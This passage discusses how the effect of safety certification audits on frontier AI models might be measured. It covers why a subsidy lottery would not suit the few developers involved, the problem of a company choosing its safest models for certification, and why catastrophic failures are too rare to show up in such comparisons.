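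A subsidy lottery would not work for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and a subsidy would mean little to them. Researchers could instead compare models inside and outside the scope of one company's certificate, before and after the audit. They would need access to internal records, and the company might have chosen its safest models for certification. Even a careful comparison would reveal little about catastrophic failures, because they are so rare.
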